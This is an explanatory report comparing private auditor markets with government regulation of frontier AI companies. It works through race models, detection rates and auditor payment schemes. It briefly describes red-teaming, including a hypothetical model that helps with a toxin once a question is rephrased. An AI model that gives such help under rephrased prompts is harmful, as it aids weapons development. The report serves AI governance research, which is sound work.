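# Private auditors or a government regulator for AI companies: reducing catastrophic risk without overregulating

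## The two arrangements and the yardsticks for comparing them

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments can arrange outside checks on these companies' work in two basic ways. Under direct regulation, a public body inspects the companies and penalises those that break the rules. In an auditor market, companies must buy checks from government-licensed private auditors that compete for their business. Writers also call this a "regulatory market" or an "auditing ecosystem", and US bills call a licensed auditor an independent verification organisation (IVO).

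AI companies need checking because much of the harm from a bad AI system would fall on people outside the company. A company whose model helps a stranger make a biological weapon pays for only a small fraction of the damage. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality, and a company that can ignore it will spend too little on preventing it. The concern here is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale (each law sets its own threshold). But checks take time and money, and they can hold back a product that would have hurt nobody. The two yardsticks for comparing the arrangements are therefore how much catastrophic risk each one removes and how much useful development it blocks needlessly.

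### What there is to check

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, sort the checks by their object: the model, the company's security, and its governance.

Checks on the model measure what it can do and how it behaves. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can score. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make the model produce what its developer forbids, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Black-box testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, as any customer does; white-box testers examine its internal workings, and gray-box testers have a level of access in between. Security audits test whether a thief could break into the company's systems and copy the model. Governance audits mostly involve reviewing documents on how the company identifies risks, who is responsible for them, and what happens in an emergency.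 Every check or audit requires someone to develop the test, collect the evidence and judge it, and different people can do each step.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as outsiders verifying a company's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to look at the whole company, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it, for instance when staff use it internally or when someone steals it. They also grade audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet has the techniques or the organisation for either of the top two levels, and government inspectors would face the same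 technical limits as private auditors. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

### Direct regulation, from rule to penalty

The conventional regulatory tools are detailed rules, with penalties for breaking them, and licences that a company must hold before it may operate. Suppose a hypothetical company, Larkspur, is about to release a new model. The legislature has put an agency in charge of biological-weapon risk, and the agency has written a rule requiring developers to run a named set of tests before release, reach a stated pass mark and file the results. After Larkspur files, inspectors with legal power to demand records and rerun the tests find that the model gives real help with a toxin once the tester rephrases the question. The agency fines Larkspur for a misleading report and forbids the release until the company fixes the fault. Larkspur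 may appeal to a court.

If researchers discover a new way around the model's safeguards that the named tests miss, the agency has to amend its rule, usually by the same slow procedure that produced it. Until then, a developer can lawfully release a model that passes the old tests.

An agency can regulate companies directly without rigid rules. It can set the result a company must achieve and leave the method to the company, which scholars call performance-based regulation, or it can require the company to write and follow its own plan for managing risk. Some criticism of government regulators is really about rigid rules, which a government can drop without hiring private auditors.

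### The auditor market, from licence to penalty

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out the fullest plan for an auditor market in Clark and Hadfield (2020), *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, first released in December 2019, and restated it in Hadfield and Clark (2023), *Regulatory Markets*. Clark was at OpenAI when the first paper was released and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, also advised OpenAI. Both therefore had ties to companies that the scheme would cover, although it would restrict those companies.

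Under the private-auditor arrangement, the government sets the outcome, either as a number (a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle (the public keeps its confidence in road safety). Private auditors devise the methods for reaching it. Companies must sign up with a licensed auditor, but they can choose which one and can switch.

Companies might pick the most lenient auditor. The rest of the scheme depends on Clark and Hadfield's answer to this worry, which is that auditors will compete only on cost and efficiency because the licence holds quality fixed. To win and keep a licence, an auditor must show that its methods achieve the outcome the government has set.

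The journal version of *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) works through the case of biological weapons, and the same steps can be applied to Larkspur. The government announces a date from which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts grants the licences, using a general test of whether an applicant's work justifies high confidence that even the best known attacks on a model would not help a terrorist make a listed toxin. Suppose three auditors qualify. One relies on biologists who question the model by hand, another on software that searches for prompts that defeat the safeguards, and the third on a mixture. Larkspur compares prices and waiting times and signs with the second. The software finds the rephrased question, and the auditor, which has authority from both the contract and the government, orders a fix and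 collects a fine.

Meanwhile the government checks the auditor. Its experts might attack a sample of the models that the auditor has passed. If the attacks succeed easily, the government can attach conditions to the auditor's licence, or suspend or revoke it, in which case Larkspur has to find another auditor. When a new attack appears, the auditor can add it to its tests at once, without anyone having to amend a rule.

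The licence holds quality fixed quite well for self-driving cars, since a government can count the accidents among each auditor's clients. With biological weapons, there is nothing to count until it is too late, so the licence depends on what a group of experts means by "high confidence". For catastrophic risk, the government therefore needs much of the expertise whose scarcity was the reason for turning to private auditors. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, a workshop of 33 experts in April 2024 similarly concluded that governments still lacked clear goals for safe AI and needed stronger technical expertise to oversee private auditors.

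The plan's other weakness is competition among auditors. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers would hardly support a competitive market, since each auditor needs several clients and must fear losing them. Frontier AI has close to that number. They also describe weak competition in England and Wales, where a 2007 law set up approved regulators for legal services under a public board, much as their plan would. By the time of the first paper there were nine regulators but still little competition, because each oversaw a particular professional title and a solicitor who wanted to change regulator would have had to retrain.

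### The case for private auditors

Hadfield and Clark call the main problem with government regulation a technical deficit. Legislators and agencies can say that an AI system must be safe or have human oversight, but they lack the knowledge to turn this into requirements an engineer could follow. The AI companies have that knowledge, and they also have more money to spend on research. Hadfield and Clark note that in 2017 the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion, while Google's parent Alphabet alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development. A market for audits would give investors a reason to fund better checking tools, and would give safety engineers a reason to leave the AI companies and start firms that build these tools.

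AI laboratories also move faster than legislatures, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman write that AI development cycles take weeks or months, while regulators take years. (Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs.) Brundage and colleagues add that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and that leaving audits to private bodies stops any single institution from holding all the power over AI oversight.

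The gap in money and pay is plain, but the claim that public employees cannot build good checking tools is more of an assertion. Hadfield and Clark write, "This is just not what the public sector is good at." There is also evidence against it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. China's state standards body quickly wrote numerical tests for generative AI, which require a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Nobody yet knows whether these tests make models safer.

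Another argument for auditors is much weaker for frontier AI. Clark and Hadfield point out that a government could watch five or ten auditors instead of 1,000 companies. That would make it much easier to oversee, for example, software that screens job applicants. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the government might have as many auditors to watch as it would companies.

### The case for a government regulator

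Advocates of public control begin with accountability. How much risk to accept in return for faster progress is a question of values, and voters can remove a government that answers it badly, but not a standards committee or an auditing firm. Hadfield and Clark accept this and call the alternative a democratic deficit, so their plan leaves the choice of outcomes to the state. Hadfield and Freedman add that only a government can impose a minimum standard on every company, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw licences.

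That much is compatible with private auditors. The argument for public inspectors in particular rests on secrecy and financial incentives. A thorough test for biological or cyber weapons produces a description of how to misuse the model, and government staff can hold security clearances and have a legal right of entry. Public inspectors also have no paying client, whereas a private auditor selected by the company has a motive to be lenient so that the company will select it again.

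Stein and colleagues looked at how nine high-risk fields, mostly in the United States, divide auditing between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies did more of it when outsiders could suffer great harm, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, the state takes part at every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state only checks the auditors. By these criteria, frontier AI looks more like aviation than like radio devices. The study's ranking of nine cases gives a reason to expect public involvement, but it describes what governments do and did not measure whether their involvement makes anyone safer.

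Public inspectors are susceptible to pressure too. Capture occurs when a regulator or an auditor comes to serve the companies it is meant to check. It can happen through lobbying and campaign money, through friendships and careers that cross between agency and industry, or because the regulator depends on the industry for information. An auditor market keeps all of these channels, since a government still oversees it, and the sale of audits adds another. But the market also creates rivals who would profit from exposing an auditor that cheats.

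### Two ways of being wrong

A government underregulates when it lets companies skip safety work that society would be better off requiring, and overregulates when it slows or punishes development that society would be better off allowing. Whether a given rule is too lax or too strict depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a test delays a model by some months, the delay costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, and the disaster the test might prevent would cost $1 trillion. The test is worth requiring if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in a thousand. A government that waives the test when the true reduction is one in a hundred saves $1 billion but accepts an expected loss of $10 billion. If the reduction is only one in a million, requiring the test gives up $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. Nobody can say with confidence which figure is closer for today's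 models. Competition also matters. In a formal model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, companies in a race sometimes skip safety work that society would want, but in other cases society gains from the speed.

The same rule can lead to both errors in turn. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) discusses laws that apply to any model above a technical threshold. When developers began to get large gains from extra training after the main training run, many of these thresholds failed to cover the resulting "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier. As ordinary models grow, a fixed threshold also comes to cover small firms whose models are not dangerous. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, which a public agency could do as well as a private auditor.

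David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can still easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is visible, industries and habits depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. This Collingridge dilemma is more basic than the pacing problem, because even a regulator as quick as the laboratories would not know the harm in advance. In the past, governments often waited for the harm before acting, but the harm from a catastrophic risk could be far too great for that approach. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people in 1937.

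Collingridge advised preferring decisions that remain easy to correct. An auditor market has an advantage here because auditors can revise their methods without new legislation. But the market itself can become hard to change. Clark and Hadfield cite credit rating agencies, whose ratings came to be used in so many financial rules that regulators could no longer credibly threaten to strip a bad agency of its approved status.

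### Who does which task

Few people propose either arrangement in its pure form. Brundage and colleagues want audits that are "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", with the government accrediting auditors and punishing negligent ones. Clark and Hadfield would make the private check compulsory, while Ball would make it voluntary. Under Ball's proposal, only developers that opt in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the model. Stein and colleagues, who make the fuller case for public inspectors, would still have private firms carry out governance audits, security audits and black-box tests under public oversight. They would reserve tests that need access to the inside of a model and touch on national security for public bodies or experts those bodies appoint.

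The main disagreement is over that last group of tests. Brundage and colleagues would let private auditors run these too, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors and security testers already handle other firms' secrets this way. These tests are also the most directly relevant to catastrophic risk, so the practical choice between auditors and a regulator is largely about who runs them, who pays, and whether the government could tell if they went wrong.

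## When competing AI companies need regulating and when they do not

An outside check on an AI company is worthwhile only if the company would otherwise skip safety work that is worth doing. The usual reason to expect this is competition, since a company that spends months on testing may lose the market to a rival that does not. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used a small mathematical model of a race and found that competition leads companies to skip worthwhile safety work only for some combinations of risk and speed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han added auditors and regulators to the race in *Both Eyes Open* (2023; journal version, Bova et al., 2024).

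### A race between two companies

Two companies compete to be first with a powerful new AI system. A company that does all its safety work needs W rounds of development, where a round is any fixed stretch of time. The winner takes a prize B, and companies that finish together share it. Safety work costs a company c in every round. A company that skips this work saves the cost and develops s times faster, so it finishes after W/s rounds. But it also runs a disaster risk, p_r, the chance that skipping safety work causes a disaster and wipes out everything it has won. The chance that it avoids disaster is p = 1 − p_r.

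The speed gain s is easier to picture as the share of development time that safety work takes up. If skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast, that work takes up a third of a careful company's time. If skipping it makes the company four times as fast, the share is three quarters.

Han and colleagues compare the average amount a company wins per round. Companies also earn a little by selling early products during the race, but this hardly matters when the prize is large and can be won soon, and the table below leaves it out.

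| | Rival does its safety work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company does its safety work** | B/2W − c | −c |
| **Company skips it** | p·s·B/W | p·s·B/2W |

Two careful companies finish together after W rounds, so each gets half the prize B, spread over those W rounds, minus the cost of safety. A careful company with a careless rival comes second, so it pays for safety and wins nothing. The careless rival wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, or s·B/W per round, and keeps it with probability p. Two careless companies also finish early, but they split the prize, and each keeps its half with probability p.

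In the paper's main example, the prize is worth 100 per round and the cost of safety work, c, is 1. The thresholds below omit c because it makes almost no difference.

### The dilemma zone

Suppose first that the two companies had to make the same choice. Each would win B/2W if both were careful and p·s·B/2W if both were careless. Society, which in this model means the two companies together, is therefore better off with safety when p·s is below 1, or equivalently when p_r > 1 − 1/s. Safety work takes up a share 1 − 1/s of development time, so it is worth doing when the chance of disaster is larger than that share.

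Real competitors choose separately. Han and colleagues imagine a population of companies that race in pairs. Now and then a company compares its results with another's and tends to copy whichever strategy earned more, and very occasionally one tries something new. Over a long time, the population mostly ends up with the strategy that is more likely to spread from a single company to all the others. Game theorists call this strategy risk-dominant, and there is a simple test for it: it is the better choice for a company that thinks its rival equally likely to do either thing. (The "risk" in the name is uncertainty about the rival and has nothing to do with disasters.)

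When companies meet careful and careless rivals equally often, a careful company averages B/(4W). A careless one averages half of (p·s·B/W + p·s·B/(2W)), or 3p·s·B/(4W). Safety spreads only when the careful company averages more, which requires p·s to be below 1/3.

The dilemma zone is between 1/3 and 1, where society wants safe development but competing companies choose unsafe development. Below 1/3, disaster is so likely that companies choose safe development without a regulator. Above 1, they choose unsafe development, and in the model society is better off as a result.

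Two cases show the difference. Case A, which Bova and colleagues use in several of their charts, has a speed gain of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 60%. Case B has a speed gain of 4 and a disaster risk of 50%. Case B comes from their example about language models that spread misinformation, which they call purely illustrative. Payoffs are per company per round, and the prize is worth 100 per round.

| | Case A | Case B |
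|---|---|---|
| p·s | 0.6 | 2 |
| Both careful | 50 | 50 |
| Both careless | 30 | 100 |
| Careless against a careful rival | 60 | 200 |
| Careful against a careless rival | 0 | 0 |

In case A, a company does better by skipping safety work whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 30 instead of 0 if the rival is careless. Both companies therefore skip it and get 30 each. A regulator that forced both to be careful would raise that to 50. In case B, the same regulator would cut their winnings from 100 to 50. If the speed gain were 1.5 and the risk 80%, p·s would be 0.3 and the regulator would have nothing to do.

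The zone's position depends heavily on the speed gain, s. With s = 1.5, it covers disaster risks from 33% to 78%. With s = 4, it covers risks from 75% to 92%, so a risk that clearly calls for regulation at the lower speed gain can be too small to justify it at the higher one. In their preprint, Bova and colleagues add that many people expect risk and speed to rise together, which would put more of the plausible combinations inside the zone.

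The zone also has two parts that call for different remedies. When p·s is between 1/2 and 1, as in case A, a company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so a promise to be careful is worthless unless somebody enforces it. When p·s is between 1/3 and 1/2, a company does best by matching its rival. Two careful companies then have no reason to change, and they become careless only because neither can be sure the other will stay careful. A believable agreement could be enough to prevent this, without penalties. Since carelessness is best in case A regardless of the rival, the result there does not depend on the assumption that companies learn by imitation. This matters because the preprint concedes that large AI companies may plan ahead more than imitators do.

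Both versions of *Both Eyes Open* reverse the inequality signs in the two conditions, printing p > 1/s and p > 1/(3s), which would mean that society wants caution only when disaster is unlikely. Their payoff table also appears to lack the factor s in the cell for a careless company facing a careful one. The original paper by Han and colleagues includes the factor, and its conditions, p_r > 1 − 1/s and p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), are equivalent to p·s < 1 and p·s < 1/3. The error seems to be only a misprint, since the later papers explain in words that high risks make companies careful.

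### Whose welfare the model counts

Bova and colleagues define society's preference as the outcome with the largest sum of the companies' payoffs. This sum leaves out customers who benefit from the product and people whom a disaster would hurt. In the basic model, a disaster wipes out the careless company's winnings and harms nobody else. Concluding that speed justifies a 50% chance of disaster in case B therefore means only that the companies' combined payoff would be higher. Counting harm to outsiders moves society's threshold towards caution.

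Han and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster also destroys the careful rival's earnings. The thresholds for a short race did not change, because the rival had already lost the prize and had little left to lose.

A less obvious assumption is that payoffs are counted per unit of time. In a single race, two careful companies win the whole prize between them, while two careless ones win it only with probability p, so safety would always come out ahead if payoffs were counted per race. Speed can win only because a company that finishes in a quarter of the time is credited with four times the prize per round, as if it could immediately start another race of the same kind. That is reasonable for a product that a company can withdraw, repair and relaunch, but not for a catastrophe after which there are no more races. For such a risk, the model makes speed look too attractive.

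The payoff table also assumes that if a careless company wins the race and then suffers a disaster, its careful rival still gets nothing. In case A, if the careful company could instead finish and collect the prize, it would earn 60 against a careless rival, which is more than it could get by being careless too. A company would still be tempted to be careless when its rival was careful, but universal carelessness would no longer be stable. How much regulation case A needs therefore depends partly on whether the surviving company could still collect the prize after a disaster.

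### More companies and longer races

Frontier AI has more than two competitors. With N companies, society's threshold stays at p·s = 1, but the companies' threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/[N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)], which is about 0.09 for five companies. With five companies and a speed gain of 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from a disaster risk of 33% to 94%, and companies hardly ever become careful by themselves. This is because one careless company can take the prize from all the others, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

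The prediction that larger groups will be more careless is about imagined companies that copy successful ones. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race in groups of three to five, and careless play did not rise steadily with group size. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because some of the models could recite the rules but were poor at working out expected payoffs.

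A longer race changes the conclusions more, because the cost of safety does matter when the prize is so far away that companies care mainly about their income in each round. In the paper's example, two careful companies earn 1 each per round, while two careless ones earn 2 each but keep it only if they avoid a disaster. Society then prefers safety only when the risk of disaster is above 50%. Han and colleagues find, however, that caution can spread at risks as low as 25% if some companies start out careful and then copy whatever their rival did last. Between 25% and 50%, companies can therefore be more careful than is best for society, and a government would have to encourage them to take more risks.

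This reversed dilemma depends on the payoff table's assumption that a company that copies a careless rival gets the benefits of carelessness without any disaster risk of its own. It disappeared when Han and colleagues let a disaster hit both companies equally. Bova and colleagues consider only the short race with a large prize, where the danger is too little safety work.

### People who played the race

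In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the race on people recruited online and matched in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2, but could lose all earnings from the race to a setback. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

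With a speed gain of 1.5, the original thresholds put a 60% risk inside the dilemma zone and a 90% risk well above it, where players should become careful of their own accord. The researchers also rebuilt the model for the experiment's exact rules, and careful play still wins at 90% in that version. But the participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

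Participants responded more to what their rival did than to the size of the risk. They were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those in front. These comparisons were unplanned, so they are less reliable than the planned test, which showed no difference between 60% and 90%.

If companies behave at all like these players, competition can keep them careless at levels of risk where the model predicts they would become careful without regulation, and the range of races that need regulating is wider than the formula indicates. But a 20-minute game for a few pounds is very different from a decision by a company's board. The players also risked only their own earnings, as in the basic model.

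### Catching careless companies and slowing them down

The original race included a simple regulator, which sometimes caught a company skipping safety work. The company then lost its income for that round but could still win the prize. This penalty changes nothing in a short race, because companies are racing for the prize.

Bova and colleagues model a penalty that lowers a careless company's chance of winning the prize. An auditor or regulator catches a careless company with probability p_h, the detection rate, and limits it to a fraction φ of a careful company's speed. (How hard an auditor looks depends on how the government pays it, but only the resulting detection rate matters to the company.) In their main results φ is 0.5. A company at half speed still has a one-in-three chance of beating a careful rival, because the chances are proportional to speed, and it no longer runs the disaster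 risk. To keep the formulas short, Bova and colleagues assume that neither company gets anything if both are careless and the regulator catches both.

In case A with a detection rate of 0.6, a careful company with a careless rival earns 40 per round instead of nothing, because the regulator often holds the rival back. A careless company earns 44 instead of 60 if its rival is careful, and about 19 instead of 30 if its rival is also careless. A company now earns more by being careful, whether its rival is careful (50 against 44) or careless (40 against about 19).

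The same comparison as before gives the general rule. With φ = 0.5, and ignoring c, companies settle on safety when p·s is below

(1 + 2p_h/3) / ((1 − p_h)(3 + p_h)).

| Detection rate | Companies are careful when p·s is below | Case A (p·s = 0.6) | Case B (p·s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | careless | careless |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | careful, narrowly | careless |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | careful | careless |
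| 0.8 | 2.02 | careful | careful, narrowly |

Society's threshold stays at 1 throughout, because it comes from comparing two careful companies with two careless ones that nobody interferes with. The best detection rate is 0.61, because it raises the companies' threshold to 1 as well. This agrees with the figure of around 0.6 that Bova et al. read off their charts. A single rate can work for every race because both thresholds depend only on the product p·s.

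Part of the dilemma zone remains if the detection rate is lower than this. A higher rate leads to overregulation in the model's sense, because the regulator also deters companies from going fast when society would gain from it in the model. At a rate of 0.8, this happens in every race with p·s between 1 and 2, a range that just includes case B.

Overregulation can occur even when companies do not change their behaviour. At a detection rate of 0.6, the companies in case B go on skipping safety work because they still gain more by doing so. But the regulator keeps catching and slowing them, which reduces their winnings from 100 to 64 each. Even the best detection rate therefore does harm in races that needed no regulator.

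The detection rate of 0.6 depends on the penalty. If the regulator banned the companies it caught from the race (φ = 0), a rate of about 0.45 would be enough, and 0.6 would be overregulation. Bova and colleagues regard bans as unrealistic in most cases, since governments have rarely managed to shut a powerful company out of its main market. Microsoft, their example, faced a large competition case and still operates in the same markets. The best rate also depends on what happens when two companies are caught. If they carried on at half speed and shared the prize, it would be 0.67 instead of 0.61.

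In the model, a regulator can be too good at catching careless companies because it cannot tell case A from case B. It punishes every company it catches skipping the required work, whether or not the work was worth doing, so it can be lenient only by missing some of them. A regulator that could measure the risk and drop needless requirements would have no reason to look less closely.

Bova and colleagues expect high detection rates to be hard to reach for new technology, and recommend that governments aim for the highest rate possible. If the rate turns out to be too high, the government can lighten the penalties, as long as companies still have to fix the faults. But a penalty can be too light. Suppose the regulator in case A only held the companies it caught to the normal safe speed. Against a careful rival, a careless company would then earn 50 if caught, the same as a careful company,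 and 60 on average if not. It would lose nothing by being careless, so even a very high detection rate would not make it careful.

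## How auditors are paid and why it decides audit quality

A detection rate of about 0.6 would keep companies careful in nearly all of the dilemma zone, but reaching it requires hiring staff and building tools. Bova et al. treat this as a business decision. An auditor can invest in finding careless companies or sell cheap audits that find nothing. How the government pays auditors determines which is more profitable.

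### Why good audits lose money

In the model, a good audit catches a careless company with probability p_h, and a bad audit never does. The auditor's fee exactly covers the cost of a bad audit but falls short of the cost of a good one by 1, the extra cost of doing the job properly. If a thorough audit of Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, costs $10 million more than a token one, and Larkspur pays the same fee for either, then 1 stands for $10 million.

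The assumption that fees do not cover the extra cost has some support. Bova et al. cite a British government review which found that audits that give direct evidence of harm can be extremely expensive and seldom cover the newest systems. They also expect companies to pay more to auditors likely to judge them favourably.

In the model, the government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones in advance. Clark and Hadfield rely on the licence to screen out bad auditors, so the model in effect describes what happens when that screening fails. Companies in the model do know how good their auditor is before they decide whether to do their safety work. This is plausible, since Larkspur's engineers would see which tests the auditor runs and how much access it asks for.

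A company can therefore be always careful, always careless, or conditional (careful only if its auditor is good). In case A (a speed gain of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 60%), the conditional strategy is the most profitable because safety work raises profit only when the auditor is good. In case B (a speed gain of 4 and a disaster risk of 50%), an auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 cannot deter anyone, so companies do best by always being careless.

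The simplest subsidy is a flat payment, g, for each company an auditor checks. A good auditor then nets g − 1 and a bad one nets g, so bad auditing is still more profitable by 1, however large g is. The payment has to depend on something that the government can observe and that differs between good and bad auditors. The model has two candidates, the careless companies an auditor catches and the ones it misses.

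### Paying for catches

Under a bounty incentive, the government pays an auditor an amount g only when it catches a careless company. (This is the term in the 2023 preprint by Bova et al.; the term in the journal version is "adversarial incentive".) The idea is attractive because the government pays nothing once every company is careful.

The table gives an auditor's net profit per company, with values for the main example (p_h = 0.6, g = 1.2).

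| Companies' behaviour | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 |
| Always careless | −1 + g·p_h = −0.28 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 |

Suppose Larkspur is skipping its safety work and its auditor invests in better tools, hoping to collect bounties. Larkspur notices and starts doing the work, because the auditor could now catch it. The auditor has spent its money and has nothing to catch, so it nets −1. It stops investing and gets back to 0. Larkspur notices and skips its safety work again. An auditor that could foresee all this would never invest.

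Backward induction, which means working out the last move first, gives the same result. Conditional companies are careful if the auditor is good and careless if it is bad. The auditor therefore gets −1 for being good and 0 for being bad, so it chooses to be bad. A larger bounty makes no difference, because an auditor that deters every company never collects it.

Another, simpler problem with the main example is that its bounty of 1.2 does not cover the cost of good auditing even when every company is careless. A good auditor catches only 60% of careless companies, so it loses 0.28 in that case, and the bounty would have to be above 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for it to make a profit. The simulations with a bounty of 1.2 would therefore have failed even if good auditors deterred nobody. This makes them weak evidence for the deterrence argument, though the argument does not depend on them.

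Research on law enforcement independently supports this. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) models an authority that sees only how many offenders its inspector catches. In the simplest example, the share of people who offend falls in a straight line from 100% when the inspector catches no offenders to zero when the inspector catches all of them. If the inspector catches 80% of offenders, 20% of people offend and 16% of the population is caught. If the inspector catches only 20% of offenders, 80% of people offend and 16% of the population is again caught. The authority pays the same amount in both cases, so the inspector chooses the lower, cheaper detection rate. The number caught peaks at a detection rate of 50%, and no payment based on that number can get the inspector to exceed this rate. Doubling the fine for offenders lowers the limit to 25%, at which half the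 population still offends.

In a related result, *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) shows that when the inspector moves first, as the auditor does here, giving the inspector a stronger incentive to enforce the law increases the number of offences.

Buechel and Muehlheusser's argument changes if the inspector cares strongly about preventing offences. Such inspectors are strict without a reward, and a bounty gives them a reason to be less strict, because they can collect it only if some people offend. This could matter for AI because some organisations that test frontier models are non-profits, such as METR, which Bova et al. mention for its tests of early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. A government that paid such a group for each violation it found might get less careful testing than before.

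### When bounties might work

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by an overlapping team, is slightly more favorable to bounties. Its model adds users who decide whether to adopt AI. Without a reward, regulators always do better by not enforcing the rules, however severely enforcement would punish developers. A large enough reward for catching unsafe developers can produce a cycle. Regulators enforce the rules while there are unsafe developers to catch, so developers become safe. Enforcement is then no longer worthwhile for regulators, so they stop, and unsafe developers return. In some other simulations, users never come to trust AI, and neither regulation nor safe development becomes established.

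The cycle includes periods of safety, whereas the bounty in *Both Eyes Open* has almost no effect. One likely reason is that developers in this later model are either safe or unsafe, and can't adjust to the quality of their own regulator as the conditional companies in the earlier model can.

How much companies know about their auditors is therefore crucial. If Larkspur had to commit to safe or unsafe development before knowing whether its auditor was any good, a good auditor could still catch some unsafe development. The auditor would at least break even if the bounty times the detection rate times the share of careless companies was 1 or more. With a detection rate of 0.6, a bounty of 3 would support good auditors if at least 56% of companies were careless. If only 5% were careless, the bounty would have to be about 33. Secrecy would make bounties work better, but they would still require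 either many careless companies or a very large reward.

In 1974, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler compared penalties for weak enforcement with rewards for success and preferred rewards, according to *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021). Software companies also successfully use bounties to pay outside researchers who report security flaws. But Bova et al. point out that these companies want to know about the flaws and are not punished for them, so they have no reason to behave well only while the researchers are looking. If a regulator began to punish companies for what the researchers found, these schemes would start to resemble the bounty incentive in the model.

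### Taking pay back after a miss

Bova et al. recommend a "vigilant incentive". The government pays every auditor an amount g for each company it audits, and takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. Good auditors then earn money for deterring unsafe behaviour, even in years when they catch nobody.

| Companies' behaviour | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|
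| Always careful | −1 + g = 0.2 | g = 1.2 |
| Always careless | −1 + g·p_h² = −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 + g = 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. If Larkspur is conditional and its auditor is good, Larkspur does its safety work, so the auditor has nothing to miss, keeps its pay and nets 0.2. If the auditor is bad, Larkspur skips the work, the auditor misses this, and the government takes back the auditor's pay of 1.2. A good auditor now earns more than a bad one because its clients behave differently.

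When companies are always careless, even a good auditor will miss some of them. The detection rate is squared in this row, apparently because each race has two companies and the auditor keeps its pay only if it catches both. The chance of catching both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so the expected payment is 0.43, well below the extra cost of 1. Good auditors therefore give up where they cannot deter anyone, as in case B.

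The top row shows that the vigilant incentive fails when companies are careful whatever their auditor does. A bad auditor then has no misbehavior to miss, so it keeps the full 1.2 for doing no useful work, while a good one keeps only 0.2. Paying more does not help, since the gap is 1 at any level of g. The incentive therefore depends on companies that would misbehave if their auditor became lax.

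It also depends on the government discovering what auditors miss. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models financial auditing, with an auditor's effort proportional to the chance that someone exposes a failure times the auditor's loss if that happens. Bova et al. in effect set that chance at 100%.

Alalawi and colleagues also describe how users could take the government's role. Regulators in their model receive funding only when users adopt AI, and users refuse to adopt it if the regulator has a bad record. A good regulator can then keep its funding without catching anyone, much as a good auditor does under the vigilant incentive. This leads to effective regulation and safe development when the funding is 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, but not when enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding.

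### How much the government should pay

The vigilant incentive works in case A only if a good auditor with conditional clients nets more than a bad one. This requires g − 1 > 0, or g > 1, so the government has to pay more than the whole extra cost of a good audit.

The payment also has an upper limit if the government wants auditors to give up where they cannot deter anyone. Against companies that are always careless, good auditing is unprofitable when −1 + g·p_h² is below 0, which means g is below 1/p_h². With a detection rate of 0.6, this limit is about 2.8. Any payment between 1 and 2.8 therefore gives auditors a reason to be good when their clients are conditional, but not when their clients are always careless. Bova et al. describe both effects but do not calculate the upper limit. In the Larkspur example, the government would pay between $10 million and $28 million per company.

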